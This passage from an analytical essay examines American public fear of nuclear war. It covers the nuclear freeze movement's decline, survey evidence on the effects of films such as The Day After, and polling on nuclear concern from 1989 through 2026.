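The theory is less useful for defining in advance what counts as an opportunity. Divided elites or an unpopular policy preceded almost every movement, so it is easy to find an opportunity afterward. Meyer has acknowledged this problem. Meyer and Minkoff (2004) quote a warning he co-wrote that the concept could become "a sponge that soaks up every aspect of the social movement environment".

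In 1950 Truman approved the hydrogen bomb, a far more destructive weapon, over the objections of eminent scientists, yet no mass movement appeared. Meyer can answer that Americans feared the Soviet Union too much at the time to protest. But they were also very worried about Soviet power after the invasion of Afghanistan, and the freeze movement began to spread within a year. Meyer would need to specify how much fear of an enemy is enough to prevent protest.

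It is hard to tell whether the freeze movement or the divisions among politicians came first. Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution after the Vermont town meetings and more than a year after the Massachusetts referendum. The divisions helped the movement reach a national audience, but the movement had also given politicians a reason to break with the president. Meyer recognizes that each influenced the other, which makes his account more realistic but harder to test against the view that good organizing created the movement's opportunity.

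### How the movement lost momentum

On March 23, 1983, during the House debate on the freeze, Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to destroy Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. Critics called it "Star Wars". Reagan said he wanted security that did not depend on threatening retaliation, so he too was promising an escape from nuclear weapons. Some of his allies had wanted to use missile defense to counter the freeze movement. The physicist Edward Teller had written to him in July 1982 that it would be "a uniquely effective reply" to the movement.

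Maar thinks the freeze may never have recovered from this speech. The evidence for an immediate effect is weaker, since the House passed its freeze resolution six weeks later and average support for a freeze in the 1983 polls was about the same as in 1982. The missile defense proposal was also not purely a reaction to the movement. Isaacson noted in *Reagan for the Defense* that a White House paper had promised research on missile defense in space in October 1981. Missile defense probably did not change many people's minds about the freeze, but it gave people who disliked the arms race a reason to support Reagan.

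The House resolution was a second setback for the campaign, although it appeared to grant the campaign's one simple demand. Activists now had to explain why the resolution had not brought about a freeze, and why members who had voted for it could also vote for the MX missile. To follow the explanation, people had to understand the details of arms control, which the original proposal had not required.

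In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, which made it harder to argue for any agreement with Moscow. By the end of the year, the first new American missiles had arrived in Europe and Soviet negotiators had walked out of the arms talks. Wittner says media coverage of the freeze movement fell rapidly after 1983, even though *The Day After* aired that November. This decline doesn't fit the idea that people protest when arms control breaks down, and reassurance can hardly explain how it started. The Senate's rejection of a freeze that autumn and the approaching election probably mattered more, because the campaign's next steps now depended on politicians.

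Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but he softened his language in 1984. In a speech that January he imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, meeting an American couple, Jim and Sally, and talking about their children. The Democrats put the freeze in their platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a central issue. The movement had joined the Democratic campaign, and its political committee, Freeze Voter '84, could not prevent Reagan's re-election, so the Democrats' defeat was also a defeat for the movement.

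Martin also blames the movement's moderation. It had no militant wing whose civil disobedience might have made politicians prefer a deal with the moderates. Such a wing might have kept up the pressure after 1983, but it would also have risked losing the bishops, Republicans and small towns whose support had made the freeze unusual. The women who camped outside the missile base at Greenham Common in England used civil disobedience, but the missiles still arrived.

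Reassurance better explains the movement's decline after the 1984 election. In his inaugural address of January 1985, Reagan said he sought the total elimination of nuclear weapons. Arms talks resumed that March, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and the two leaders met in Geneva in November. Once the superpowers were discussing how to reverse the arms race, a campaign to stop it had much less to demand. The campaign faded while many people were still afraid of war, and in 1987 it merged with SANE, the old test-ban organization, to form the group later known as Peace Action.

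## Whether films, books and science publicity raised fear

The freeze campaign was past its peak when *The Day After* aired in November 1983. Its supporters hoped the film would bring in new members, and its opponents feared it would. Both sides assumed that vivid depictions of nuclear war drive public fear.

The belief that films, books and science publicity raised nuclear fear combines three claims: that vivid works make people worry more, think war is more likely, and take action. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a film can upset people without making them think war is more likely, and people who are upset may still do nothing.

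### *On the Beach* and the Eisenhower cabinet

In the film *On the Beach*, based on Nevil Shute's 1957 novel, a nuclear war has wiped out the northern hemisphere and Australians are waiting for the fallout to reach them. Many choose suicide. Eisenhower's cabinet discussed the film in December 1959, the month it opened. Leo Hoegh, the civil defense director, complained that it "produced a feeling of utter hopelessness" and undermined his efforts to get people to prepare. The State Department and the United States Information Agency warned, in an analysis Boyer cites from Eisenhower's papers, that the film's emotional appeal might turn audiences toward "radical solutions" and away from disarmament with safeguards.

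There is little sign that the film made people give up, as Hoegh thought it would, or demand a ban on the bomb, as the analysts thought it might. Few Americans had prepared for an attack before the film, and less than two years later millions asked the government how to build a shelter. SANE held its biggest rally five months after the film opened, but the test-ban movement had been growing since 1957.

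The film also seems to have had little effect on whether people expected a war. Gallup's figure barely moved between October 1959 and May 1960, and jumped only after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane.

### An experiment during the lull

In the Missouri experiment of 1970, the sociologists Granberg and Faye showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to Fiske, the film made the students more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their views on nuclear policy. Boyer reports that they became more resistant to the idea of nuclear war. The two accounts are compatible, because someone can find nuclear war more horrible and still think that nuclear weapons prevent it.

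The experiment is a useful test of whether films could start a wave of fear by reminding people of a danger they had forgotten, because it took place during the lull, when few of the students can have been thinking much about the bomb. Nobody tested the students again later to see how long their anxiety lasted, but studies of *The Day After* suggest that it would have faded within weeks.

### *The Fate of the Earth*

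Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* appeared in the *New Yorker* in February 1982 and as a book that spring. Schell argued that a full-scale nuclear war could cause human extinction, and that this would be worse than the deaths of everyone alive because it would also prevent all future generations from being born.

The book came too late to have started the third wave, since the freeze had won its first referendums more than a year earlier. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) reports two *Newsweek* polls that happened to be taken before and after the magazine version appeared. The share of Americans who said they frequently thought and worried about the chances of nuclear war was 18% in the autumn of 1981 and 19% in March 1982. Another 47% in the first poll and 49% in the second said they were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds.

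Most adults did not read the *New Yorker*, so these polls could not have detected an effect limited to its readers. Schell's book may have mattered more through other people's work. Overpeck (2012) points out in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* that the screenwriter of *The Day After* listed it among his main sources, so it could have helped to shape what a television audience saw a year later even if it had little direct effect on the general public.

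### Nuclear winter in the Sunday paper

On October 30, 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan told readers of *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that nuclear war could wreck the global climate. His theory grew partly out of a dust storm that a spacecraft found on Mars in 1971. The dust had warmed the upper atmosphere but cooled the ground by blocking sunlight. Sagan and his colleagues later asked whether nuclear explosions could do the same on Earth. In 1982 the atmospheric scientists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from burning cities, forests and oil fields would also darken the sky.

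Sagan's team combined the two effects. In its main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war would cut sunlight to a few percent of normal and lower surface temperatures to −25°C, killing crops and livestock. The team called this nuclear winter. Other scientists reported in 1986 that the effects would probably be milder, with serious crop failures but not human extinction.

Sagan publicized the theory before the full paper appeared in *Science* that December. His team hired a public relations firm, which recruited artists to picture the frozen Earth and promoted a conference in Washington. Five hundred people and a hundred media representatives attended, and Soviet scientists took part by satellite. Sagan knew readers might prefer not to think about the theory, and he urged them to resist "denial". But a box in *Parade* headed "Something You Can Do" suggested only that they write to Reagan and the Soviet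 leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell thinks this was a very small remedy for such a large danger.

It is almost impossible to isolate the effect of Sagan's campaign, because *The Day After* aired three weeks later.

### Preparing for a panic

*The Day After* is about ordinary people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, and Kansas City before and after a Soviet attack. Some die instantly, and others slowly from radiation. Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive, had the idea after he saw *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. By the time the film was ready, the nuclear freeze had become a national issue, and campaigners saw the film as free publicity. "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue," said Janet Michaud of the Campaign Against Nuclear War.

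Freeze groups organized viewing parties and discussions, and sent speakers to radio and television stations. One group licensed the phone number 800-NUCLEAR. William Rusher, the publisher of the conservative *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria". The White House prepared talking points, and its communications director, David Gergen, said the film would leave many people feeling hopeless, much as Hoegh had said of *On the Beach*. Psychiatric warnings were common, and Daniel, Wolff and Smith describe stressful psychological effects as "widely predicted". Physicians for Social Responsibility had its members keep the next day free for distressed viewers.

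The expected panic did not happen. Overpeck reports that the hotlines for distressed viewers stayed largely quiet. One student in Lawrence planned to "curl up with my teddy bear and watch the end of the world". Some people did leave the room during the attack scene, and some children were frightened.

### What the surveys found

Researchers knew about the broadcast weeks ahead, so several teams could question people before and after it. The studies Fiske reviewed used national, local and classroom samples, and followed people for minutes to months. The political scientists Feldman and Sigelman found that people thought about nuclear war more afterward, especially less-educated viewers and those who had read about or discussed the film.

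Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned members of the public two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward. They found larger effects than Fiske did and disagreed with her on two important points.

| Outcome | Fiske's review | Schofield and Pavelchak's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about nuclear war | Rose, then faded after several weeks | Changed substantially |
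| Feelings about nuclear war | Somewhat more worry and hopelessness | More passive, depressed reactions |
| Estimated likelihood of war | No real change | Changed |
| Belief that one's own political action could help | No real change | Fell |
| Intention to act | Rose, mainly to seek information | Rose, especially among viewers |

The disagreement may come partly from how researchers tried to isolate the film's effect. Schofield and Pavelchak found that many of the changes occurred in people who had not watched it, and concluded that the public controversy had contributed to its impact. If so, comparing viewers with nonviewers would show little difference, even if the publicity had affected both groups. But comparing everyone before and after the broadcast would also pick up the effects of other news, such as the Soviet negotiators' walkout from the arms talks three days after the film aired.

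Expectations about the film mattered too. Fiske cites an experiment in which warnings that it would be upsetting probably made it more upsetting.

The film did change how people imagined the aftermath of a nuclear war. Feldman and Sigelman and another team led by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp both found that people became much more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care, their own survival and the chance of rebuilding the country. This is the clearest evidence that a vivid work taught people something about nuclear war. Young and politically inexperienced people were especially likely to say they had learned a lot.

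*The Day After* did not persuade people to support different policies. Fiske lists more than a dozen studies that found no effect on opinions about arms control, defense spending or other nuclear policies. For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues ran national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast and found only one surprising change, a rally of support for Reagan. Perhaps a frightening film about a Soviet attack led some viewers to trust the president more. Secretary of State George Shultz may also have helped by defending the administration's policies on ABC immediately after the film.

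### A spy plane, an airliner and two media campaigns

In national polls, most of the 1983 increase in worry about nuclear war came before Sagan's article and *The Day After*. Powell reports repeated surveys in which people said whether they personally worried about the possibility of nuclear war a lot, a little or not at all. In June, 51% said they worried a lot. The figure was 59% in late September, soon after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner, and 60% on December 8.

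The December survey took place less than three weeks after the film aired, so some of its emotional effect should have remained. The film may have kept worry high as the shock of the airliner faded, but the polls show no large new rise. As with the spy plane of 1960, public feeling seems to have changed more after a confrontation than after a fictional war.

Public attention to nuclear war may have risen more than worry about it. In a December 1983 poll, 18% of respondents named a subject related to nuclear war as the country's most important problem, twice the average for the year. This fits the finding that people thought about the issue more. Even then, 52% named the economy.

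Polls suggest that expectation of nuclear war was already high before the autumn of 1983 and did not rise noticeably afterward, but they are weak evidence that it peaked in 1982. Powell averaged the polls for each year and found that 40% of people expected a nuclear war in 1982 and 39% in 1983. This difference is so small that it could easily come from the questions, some of which asked about the next few years and others about whether war was inevitable. Overpeck cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters expected nuclear war within a few years, but this is so far above Powell's averages that the question was probably worded differently.

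### Why upset viewers mostly stayed home

Fiske found that antinuclear activists differed from other Americans in thinking often about nuclear war and believing they could help prevent it. *The Day After* got viewers thinking about nuclear war often for a few weeks, but gave them little reason to believe they could help prevent it. The film ends with the hope that people and their leaders will find a way to avoid such a war, but it does not suggest how. When the ABC host Ted Koppel asked Shultz that night what citizens could do, Shultz told them to support the president's policies.

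If Schofield and Pavelchak are right that efficacy fell, the film may have both encouraged and discouraged action. A study of high school seniors from 1975 to 1984, which Powell discusses, shows a similar division. Seniors who often worried about nuclear war tended to take more interest in politics, while those who despaired of humanity's survival tended to avoid it. This was only a correlation, and despair about the bomb may have been part of a more general unhappiness.

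Some viewers telephoned 800-NUCLEAR and contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, though mostly to ask for information. More than 500 people came to a candlelight vigil in Lawrence. But these responses depended on existing groups. Crossen and colleagues found no new antinuclear crusade, and the freeze movement continued to decline.

Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had left him "greatly depressed". Powell believes it began to change Reagan's mind, leading to his later agreements with Gorbachev. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on his foreign policy, and Reagan went ahead with the missiles in Europe. Reagan had also been saying since April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won, so at most the film strengthened that belief.

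### Did the works follow the waves or sustain them?

Judging by the dates, vivid works usually follow a wave of fear. *On the Beach* reached cinemas after the fallout scare of 1959, Schell wrote after the freeze campaign had begun, and *The Day After* aired when the campaign was already in trouble. Overpeck concludes that the nuclear debate shaped the film and the response to it, not the other way around. Public interest also gives publishers and television networks a reason to produce such works, so a large supply of them may result from fear rather than cause it.

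This argument is less convincing for the beginning of the nuclear age. By 1983 most Americans already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible, so a film could do little to frighten them further. Readers of John Hersey's *Hiroshima* in 1946 had heard much less about the victims. Nobody ran a before-and-after survey of the book's effects, and the weak results of 1983 don't show that it had none.

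Vivid works may also have helped sustain the third wave by repeatedly reminding people of nuclear war, even if each work had only a brief effect. *Testament*, a film about a California town dying of radiation, opened in cinemas within weeks of *The Day After*, and songs about nuclear war were on the radio. Nearly eight in ten people still worried at least a little about nuclear war in November 1985. But two years of studies of a single broadcast cannot separate the effect of such reminders from that of the arms race.

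The evidence is stronger that they lastingly changed how people pictured nuclear war. In a March 1982 *Los Angeles Times* poll, 53% of Americans said they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war. By November 1985, 63% said so. The increase matches the short-term effect of *The Day After*, and the prospect of nuclear winter gave people another reason to dread survival. But more than half already felt this way before the film or the nuclear winter theory appeared, and Americans had been growing more pessimistic about their chances of survival since the 1950s.

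### *Oppenheimer* and *A House of Dynamite*

Two recent films offered a chance to test these ideas when nuclear war was less prominent than in 1983. *Oppenheimer* (2023) is about the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. *A House of Dynamite* (2025) follows officials who have minutes to respond to a missile heading for Chicago. According to PBS's *Netflix's 'A House of Dynamite' sparks discussion about nuclear threats*, the film became the top streaming film on Netflix and drew a reaction from the Pentagon. This shows that it reached a large audience, but not that it frightened viewers.

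No before-and-after survey seems to have measured the effect of either complete film on American adults. Surveys in Italy before and after *Oppenheimer* opened there provide some evidence, but Italians may have reacted differently from Americans. There is little research on the subject in general. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found only 256 suitable articles published since the Cold War, many of them isolated efforts. No regular survey program was ready to measure a film's effect, and nobody seems to have organized one, as researchers did in 1983.

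The closest thing to an American experiment used the trailer for *A House of Dynamite*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, commissioned a test in which 1,000 Americans watched the two-minute trailer and another 1,000 watched something unrelated. Arms Control Association's *Film Perspective* cites the results as a sign that the film might lead more people to demand action. The comparison group is a strength, since researchers studying *The Day After* in 1983 could not find many Americans who had escaped its publicity. But reactions to a trailer are weak evidence of what people will do after seeing the whole film, especially several weeks later, because the effects of *The Day After* had mostly worn off by that point.

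## The collapse of concern after 1989 and the short rises since

Many Americans stopped expecting a world war before the Cold War formally ended. At the end of 1983, just over half thought the chance of one within ten years was 50% or higher. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that this share had fallen to 29% by 1989. The expectation of nuclear war also fell, but later recovered. The first three rows of the table come from Gallup polls that Moore reports, and the last from the polling company YouGov, which asked a similar question.

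| Date of poll | Thought the US was likely to be in a nuclear war within ten years | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| April 1982 | 48% | 45% |
| 1990 or 1991 (Moore gives both dates) | 28% | 69% |
| June 1998 | 37% | 61% |
| October–November 2025 | 46% | 37% |

The 2025 figure is only two points below that of April 1982, when the freeze movement was approaching its peak. The comparison is rough, because YouGov samples volunteers from an online panel, while Gallup telephoned a random sample in 1998. Even so, most of the decline in the expectation of nuclear war seems to have reversed, though no movement like the freeze has accompanied the rise.

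In 1986 and 1987, more than a fifth of Americans still named fear of war as the country's greatest problem. After the collapse that followed, public concern appears to have stayed low. Fond, Volmert and colleagues wrote in *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) that nuclear weapons ranked "exceptionally low" among the public's concerns. They were writing for the FrameWorks Institute, which advises advocates on how to communicate, and their readers wanted to raise public concern.

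Activism shrank too. *How to Save the World* describes a local peace group's march to a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in August 2023, on the eve of the Hiroshima anniversary. Although *Oppenheimer* had just opened in cinemas, Meyer could see no more than a couple of dozen people in the group's own photographs. The government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had survived the loss of public interest in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, but the State Department absorbed it at the end of the 1990s.

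### People fear the owner more than the weapon

By 1989 many Americans had stopped expecting war and found the missiles much less frightening, probably because they no longer saw the Soviet Union as a country that might attack them. The size of the arsenals cannot explain the change, since the superpowers still had tens of thousands of warheads.

A 1998 Gallup poll asked Americans whether each of nine countries would pose a serious threat to world peace if it had nuclear weapons. 89% said Iraq would and 83% said Iran would, the two highest figures, although neither country had a bomb. Only 48% said the same of Russia, which had thousands, and 13% of Britain. In 2025, YouGov similarly found that 84% were concerned about North Korea having nuclear weapons and 30% about France, which has a much larger arsenal.

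The 29% figure is from 1989, two years before the Soviet Union dissolved, so people must have been responding to a friendlier Soviet Union, not to its disappearance. Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 treaty on missiles in Europe may also have reassured them, but it was part of the same change in relations, and the polls can't be used to separate their effects.

*Trends in Nuclear Security Assessments* reports six national surveys that University of New Mexico researchers conducted from 1993 to 2003. By 2003, only 21% of respondents placed the threat from Russia's nuclear weapons in the top part of a scale from 0 to 10, half the share that did so for China's.

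People also became more comfortable with the American arsenal. The researchers combined seven ratings of the risks it posed at home, including accidents, transport and unauthorized use. The average fell from 6.06 in 1993 to 4.93 in 2003. Over the same years, people came to see the weapons as more important to American influence abroad. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the weapons to seem less useful after the Cold War.

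Views of other countries' weapons changed little. A second index, which covered nuclear war, the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear terrorism, stood at 6.52 in 2003 and had varied by only about a third of a point in ten years. Most people reasonably thought the Soviet breakup had made the spread of nuclear weapons more likely.

These ratings do not necessarily contradict the collapse in expectation of war. The series began in 1993, so it cannot show how much higher people would have rated the danger ten years earlier. Several questions also asked about events anywhere in the world, and people could think a nuclear explosion was fairly likely somewhere without expecting one in the United States. In Gallup's 1998 poll, 66% thought other countries' nuclear weapons seriously threatened world peace, but only 41% thought they threatened American security.

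The steady ratings fit Weart's idea that nuclear fear became less visible without going away, but as with the Cold War polls, people may just have been giving a cautious answer.

In the New Mexico surveys, Americans' sense of security began to decline before September 11, 2001. In 1997 a majority thought the country and the world had become more secure since the Cold War. That share was already lower in 1999, and by 2003 it had fallen by about ten points.

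### India and Pakistan, 1998

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Gallup polled Americans in early June and found that 37% thought their country was likely to be in a nuclear war within ten years, nine points more than at the start of the decade. Moore nevertheless concluded that the tests had little effect on opinion. He may be right. Gallup had not asked the question for at least seven years, so some or all of the increase could have come before the tests.

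The New Mexico surveys give a closer before-and-after comparison. People rated how the Soviet breakup had affected the spread of nuclear weapons, from 0 (greatly reduced) to 10 (greatly increased). The average rose from 6.04 in 1997 to 6.62 in 1999, then fell to 6.10 in 2001. If the tests caused this rise, their effect wore off within about three years.

But people in 1999 also gave higher ratings to the risks of making, moving and storing American nuclear weapons, and those ratings fell back by 2001 as well. Nuclear tests in South Asia should not have affected those ratings. Perhaps the people in the 1999 sample, or Americans as a whole, were more anxious in general. The tests probably raised concern slightly and briefly.

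### Nuclear terrorism after 2001

The New Mexico ratings of the threat of nuclear terrorism barely changed after the attacks of September 11, even though the attacks showed that terrorists would kill as many Americans as they could. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating of the current threat was 7.14 in 1999, 7.01 in 2001 and 7.10 in 2003. The forecast for the next ten years was almost as stable.

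The researchers concluded that people distinguished between the attacks they had seen and the risk from nuclear weapons. Alternatively, people may already have thought that terrorists would use a nuclear weapon if they could get one, and learned little from the attacks about how likely terrorists were to get one. The question covered terrorism anywhere in the world, so it may have missed a growing fear of an attack in the United States.

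Fear of nuclear terrorism therefore looks more like a long-standing worry than a short rise. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 44% thought terrorists or criminals were likely to use a nuclear weapon in the United States within ten years, almost as many as expected a nuclear war. A 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that 40% were extremely or very concerned about extremist groups attacking the country with nuclear weapons.

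### North Korea and a false alarm in Hawaii

In 2017 North Korea tested missiles that could reach the American mainland and what it said was a hydrogen bomb. Donald Trump threatened the country with "fire and fury". On January 13, 2018, people across Hawaii received a phone alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The alert was false, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction.

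AP-NORC began asking its question about North Korea a year later, in January 2019, after Trump had met Kim Jong Un, so the results don't cover the peak of the crisis. That month, 52% of respondents were extremely or very concerned that North Korea's nuclear program posed a direct threat to the United States. Nine later readings, the last in February 2026, all fell between 45% and 54%. Any greater alarm in 2017 had therefore subsided by early 2019. Some of the remaining worry predated the crisis. People Fond and colleagues interviewed in the spring of 2016 already named North Korea as a country that might act irrationally.

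The Hawaii alert made the danger more immediate than a film could, at least in one state. But it gave people less to protest against than the Sentinel sites had given the suburbs of Boston and Chicago. People in Hawaii could mainly complain about a state agency's mistake, which officials could fix with better procedures without changing nuclear policy.

### Russia's threats from 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and Vladimir Putin hinted within about a week that he might use nuclear weapons. By chance, AP-NORC had asked Americans about North Korea and Iran a few days before the invasion, and it asked again in March. Concern about North Korea's nuclear program rose from 45% to 51%, and concern about Iran's rose from 43% to 48%. Neither country had done much that month to alarm Americans. Sampling error could account for part of these small rises, but they suggest that a nuclear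 threat from one country made people worry more about other countries' nuclear programs.

AP-NORC also asked in March 2022 about Russia itself, and repeated the questions in February 2026.

| Question | March 2022 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The war has increased the possibility of someone using nuclear weapons | 71% | 49% |
| Extremely or very concerned about Russia using nuclear weapons against Ukraine | 61% | 43% |
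| Against other countries in Europe | 50% | 32% |
| Against the United States | 45% | 36% |
| Against the place where the respondent lives | 31% | 26% |

Concern fell most for other countries. It hardly changed for the respondent's own area, perhaps because the people who worried about their own area feared nuclear war regardless of events in Ukraine. The wording of the first question changed slightly, from "Russia's invasion of Ukraine" in 2022 to "the war between Russia and Ukraine" in 2026, but this is unlikely to explain a 22-point drop.

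This rise was probably the largest since the Cold War and may have lasted the longest. Worry about nuclear war in general declined less than worry about Russia. In March 2022, YouGov found that 69% of Americans were concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war, and in late 2025 it found that 65% were. Because these polls were almost four years apart, they can't show when the rise ended.

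### Testing, treaties and the war with Iran

At the end of October 2025, Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing nuclear weapons. People disagreed about whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights, and his vice president and secretary of defense did not clear this up. The experts Losey (2025) interviewed for *Experts* agreed that full American tests would lead other countries to test and help them catch up.

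YouGov ran its poll in the days around this announcement, so the 46% may partly reflect the news. *Western countries see World War III coming* (Ross, 2026) reports a POLITICO poll, published in February 2026, in which Americans thought a world war within five years was more likely than not. Across the five countries polled, the share expecting one had risen sharply in less than a year. More than half of Americans also expected war within five years when Gallup asked them during the Korean War and the Berlin crisis.

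The New START treaty, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy, expired on February 5, 2026. According to NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?*, this left the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in fifty years.

Attacks on Iran began three weeks later, on February 28. Concern about Iran's nuclear program was not unusually high just beforehand. In an AP-NORC poll completed five days earlier, 48% were extremely or very concerned about it, the same as in January 2019. The figure had reached 56% in January 2020, soon after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and 57% in November 2023, a month after Hamas attacked Israel. Each time, it had fallen by seven to nine points by the next poll, fourteen to twenty months later.

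These figures count only people with strong concern. When polls ask whether a nuclear Iran matters at all, a large majority says it does. Defense One (2025) reports a Reagan Institute survey from May 2025 in which 84% said that preventing Iran from getting a nuclear weapon mattered to American security. In Gallup's *Cyberterrorism, Iran's Nuclear Gains Concern Americans Most*, from February 2024, 77% called Iran's development of nuclear weapons a critical threat. The share of the public that appears concerned about Iran can therefore range from about half to more than 80%, depending on which answers are counted.

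The Yeshiva World's *MIDEAST WAR FEARS* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which only 35% approved of the war with Iran five months after it began. YouGov (2026) found in late July that 82% were very or somewhat concerned about Iran possessing nuclear weapons and 85% about North Korea. The North Korean figure had been 84% the previous autumn, before the war, and concern about Pakistan had fallen slightly. Unlike the invasion of Ukraine, the war with Iran does not seem to have made Americans more worried about other countries' nuclear weapons.

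The argument over testing continued into the autumn. The treaty banning all nuclear explosions, including those underground, turned thirty in September. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified it but it is still not in force. It also reports that the major powers' voluntary halt to testing, which dates from the 1990s, is now in doubt. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment in which the United States used ordinary explosives to learn how to detect muffled underground tests of the kind it accuses China of conducting. RT's *Ульянов* (2026) reports that in mid-November a Russian envoy was still talking about American nuclear tests as something that might resume.

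### Researchers lost interest too

These rises are hard to measure partly because researchers largely stopped studying the subject. Kause and colleagues found 256 articles on people's responses to nuclear weapons among more than 18,000 search results. The articles date from 1987 to January 2024, but most appeared either around the end of the Cold War or after 2020. Studies on most subjects multiply as science grows, so such a long gap is unusual. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*, Kause said the gap had surprised her because the weapons "never disappeared".

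The subject of the research also changed. Psychologists wrote many of the early articles, often about children's and teenagers' fear of nuclear war. Political scientists wrote most of the recent ones, which examine whether the public would approve of using nuclear weapons and what policies it supports. Their findings do not show whether Americans worry more now than they did in 1987.

Kause and colleagues see renewed interest but not yet a coherent field. Of the 483 authors, 84% published only one article, and the articles were spread across 145 journals. Only 57 articles used samples representative of the general population, and just eight measured feelings with previously validated scales. Psychologists studied worry intensively in the 1980s, but research on it is much thinner for most of the years since the Cold War.

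### Why these rises built no movement

By several measures, American opinion in 2025 and 2026 resembled opinion in 1982. About as many people expected a nuclear war. More than half saw Reagan as a nuclear risk-taker by the end of his first year, and 53% told YouGov in 2025 that they had little or no confidence in Trump's decisions about nuclear weapons. The public also wanted limits on nuclear weapons. NTI's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* reports that 91% of registered voters favored a new agreement with Russia to keep or lower the existing limits. Two organizations that campaign on nuclear policy paid for that poll, and the questions may have favored their cause, but support would probably still be high with different wording.

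A shortage of fear or of support for arms control therefore does not explain the missing movement. FrameWorks looked for an explanation in how people think about the subject. In April and May 2016 its researchers interviewed 20 leaders in technology, entertainment, finance and communications for about 90 minutes each. They also stopped 32 people on the streets of Brooklyn and Chicago for shorter conversations.

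Almost everyone associated the word "nuclear" with danger, so ignorance of the danger was not the main obstacle. People left the problem to governments, scientists or the United Nations, even if they distrusted government on other matters. One man who did not want the government running health care thought it should keep control of nuclear power. Many also believed in deterrence and saw abolition as a fantasy, including one person who answered "unicorns and rainbows" when an interviewer asked what a peaceful world would mean.

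In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, people had told Eberhart's interviewers much the same thing about leaving the bomb to the government. The FrameWorks interviews also help explain why people might want a treaty and do nothing to get it. One participant said that he could not affect the outcome of nuclear issues, and that the problems he could fix were at home, such as educating his children. Smeltz, Kafura and Weiner also found, in *Majority in US Want to Learn More about Nuclear Policy*, that Americans believe their arsenal deters attack but are less sure how it affects their own safety.

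FrameWorks' sample was small and mostly urban, and only five of the 52 people called themselves conservative, so generalizing from it to the whole country would be risky. More fundamentally, Fond and colleagues attribute public indifference to deep cultural assumptions, but Americans presumably had some of the same assumptions in 1982, when hundreds of thousands of them protested in Central Park. Assumptions that people already held then cannot by themselves explain why they later stayed home.

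Forsberg's freeze had depended on an enemy that would stop building weapons if the United States did, but Americans may no longer assume they face that kind of enemy. The people FrameWorks interviewed worried less about Russia than about terrorists and leaders they described as maniacs, and nobody expects to agree on a freeze with a terrorist group. If the danger comes from such people, the natural demands are to keep the bomb away from them and to shoot down their missiles, neither of which requires opposing the American arsenal. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, 60% gave high priority to international efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and 43% to strengthening missile defense.

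Public reaction also depended on where the threat came from. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Russia all alarmed Americans, but American voters had little power over any of them. The third wave grew so large partly because Americans were also reacting to their own president and his officials, whom they could hope to restrain. When Putin threatened to use nuclear weapons, frightened Americans had no obvious policy of their own government to protest.

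Meyer's theory of political opportunity leads to a similar conclusion, but recent history does not fit it well. Kause and colleagues list several policy changes that might have alarmed people enough to set off wider protest. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defenses since 1972, and by 2020 it had also abandoned the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the nuclear agreement with Iran. Many experts objected each time, but no mass movement followed.

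Meyer could answer that most specialists still trusted the system enough not to turn to the public, or that leaving a treaty is less frightening than talking about winning a nuclear war. Both answers are plausible but hard to disprove. He suggests that arms control may be entering a new period because the great powers' efforts have faltered.

Partisanship may be a bigger obstacle now than in 1982. Western Massachusetts towns voted for both Reagan and the freeze in 1980, and support for the freeze varied little between groups. In 2025, 88% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans lacked confidence in Trump's judgment about nuclear weapons, and Democrats were much more likely to expect a nuclear war. Issues & Insights (2026) reports that voters split 40% to 40% on which party would handle the nuclear issue better, and that 84% of each party's supporters chose their own. A campaign against the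 president's policy would therefore have trouble attracting his voters, although 85% of them told NTI's pollsters that he should accept Russia's offer to keep the New START limits for another year.

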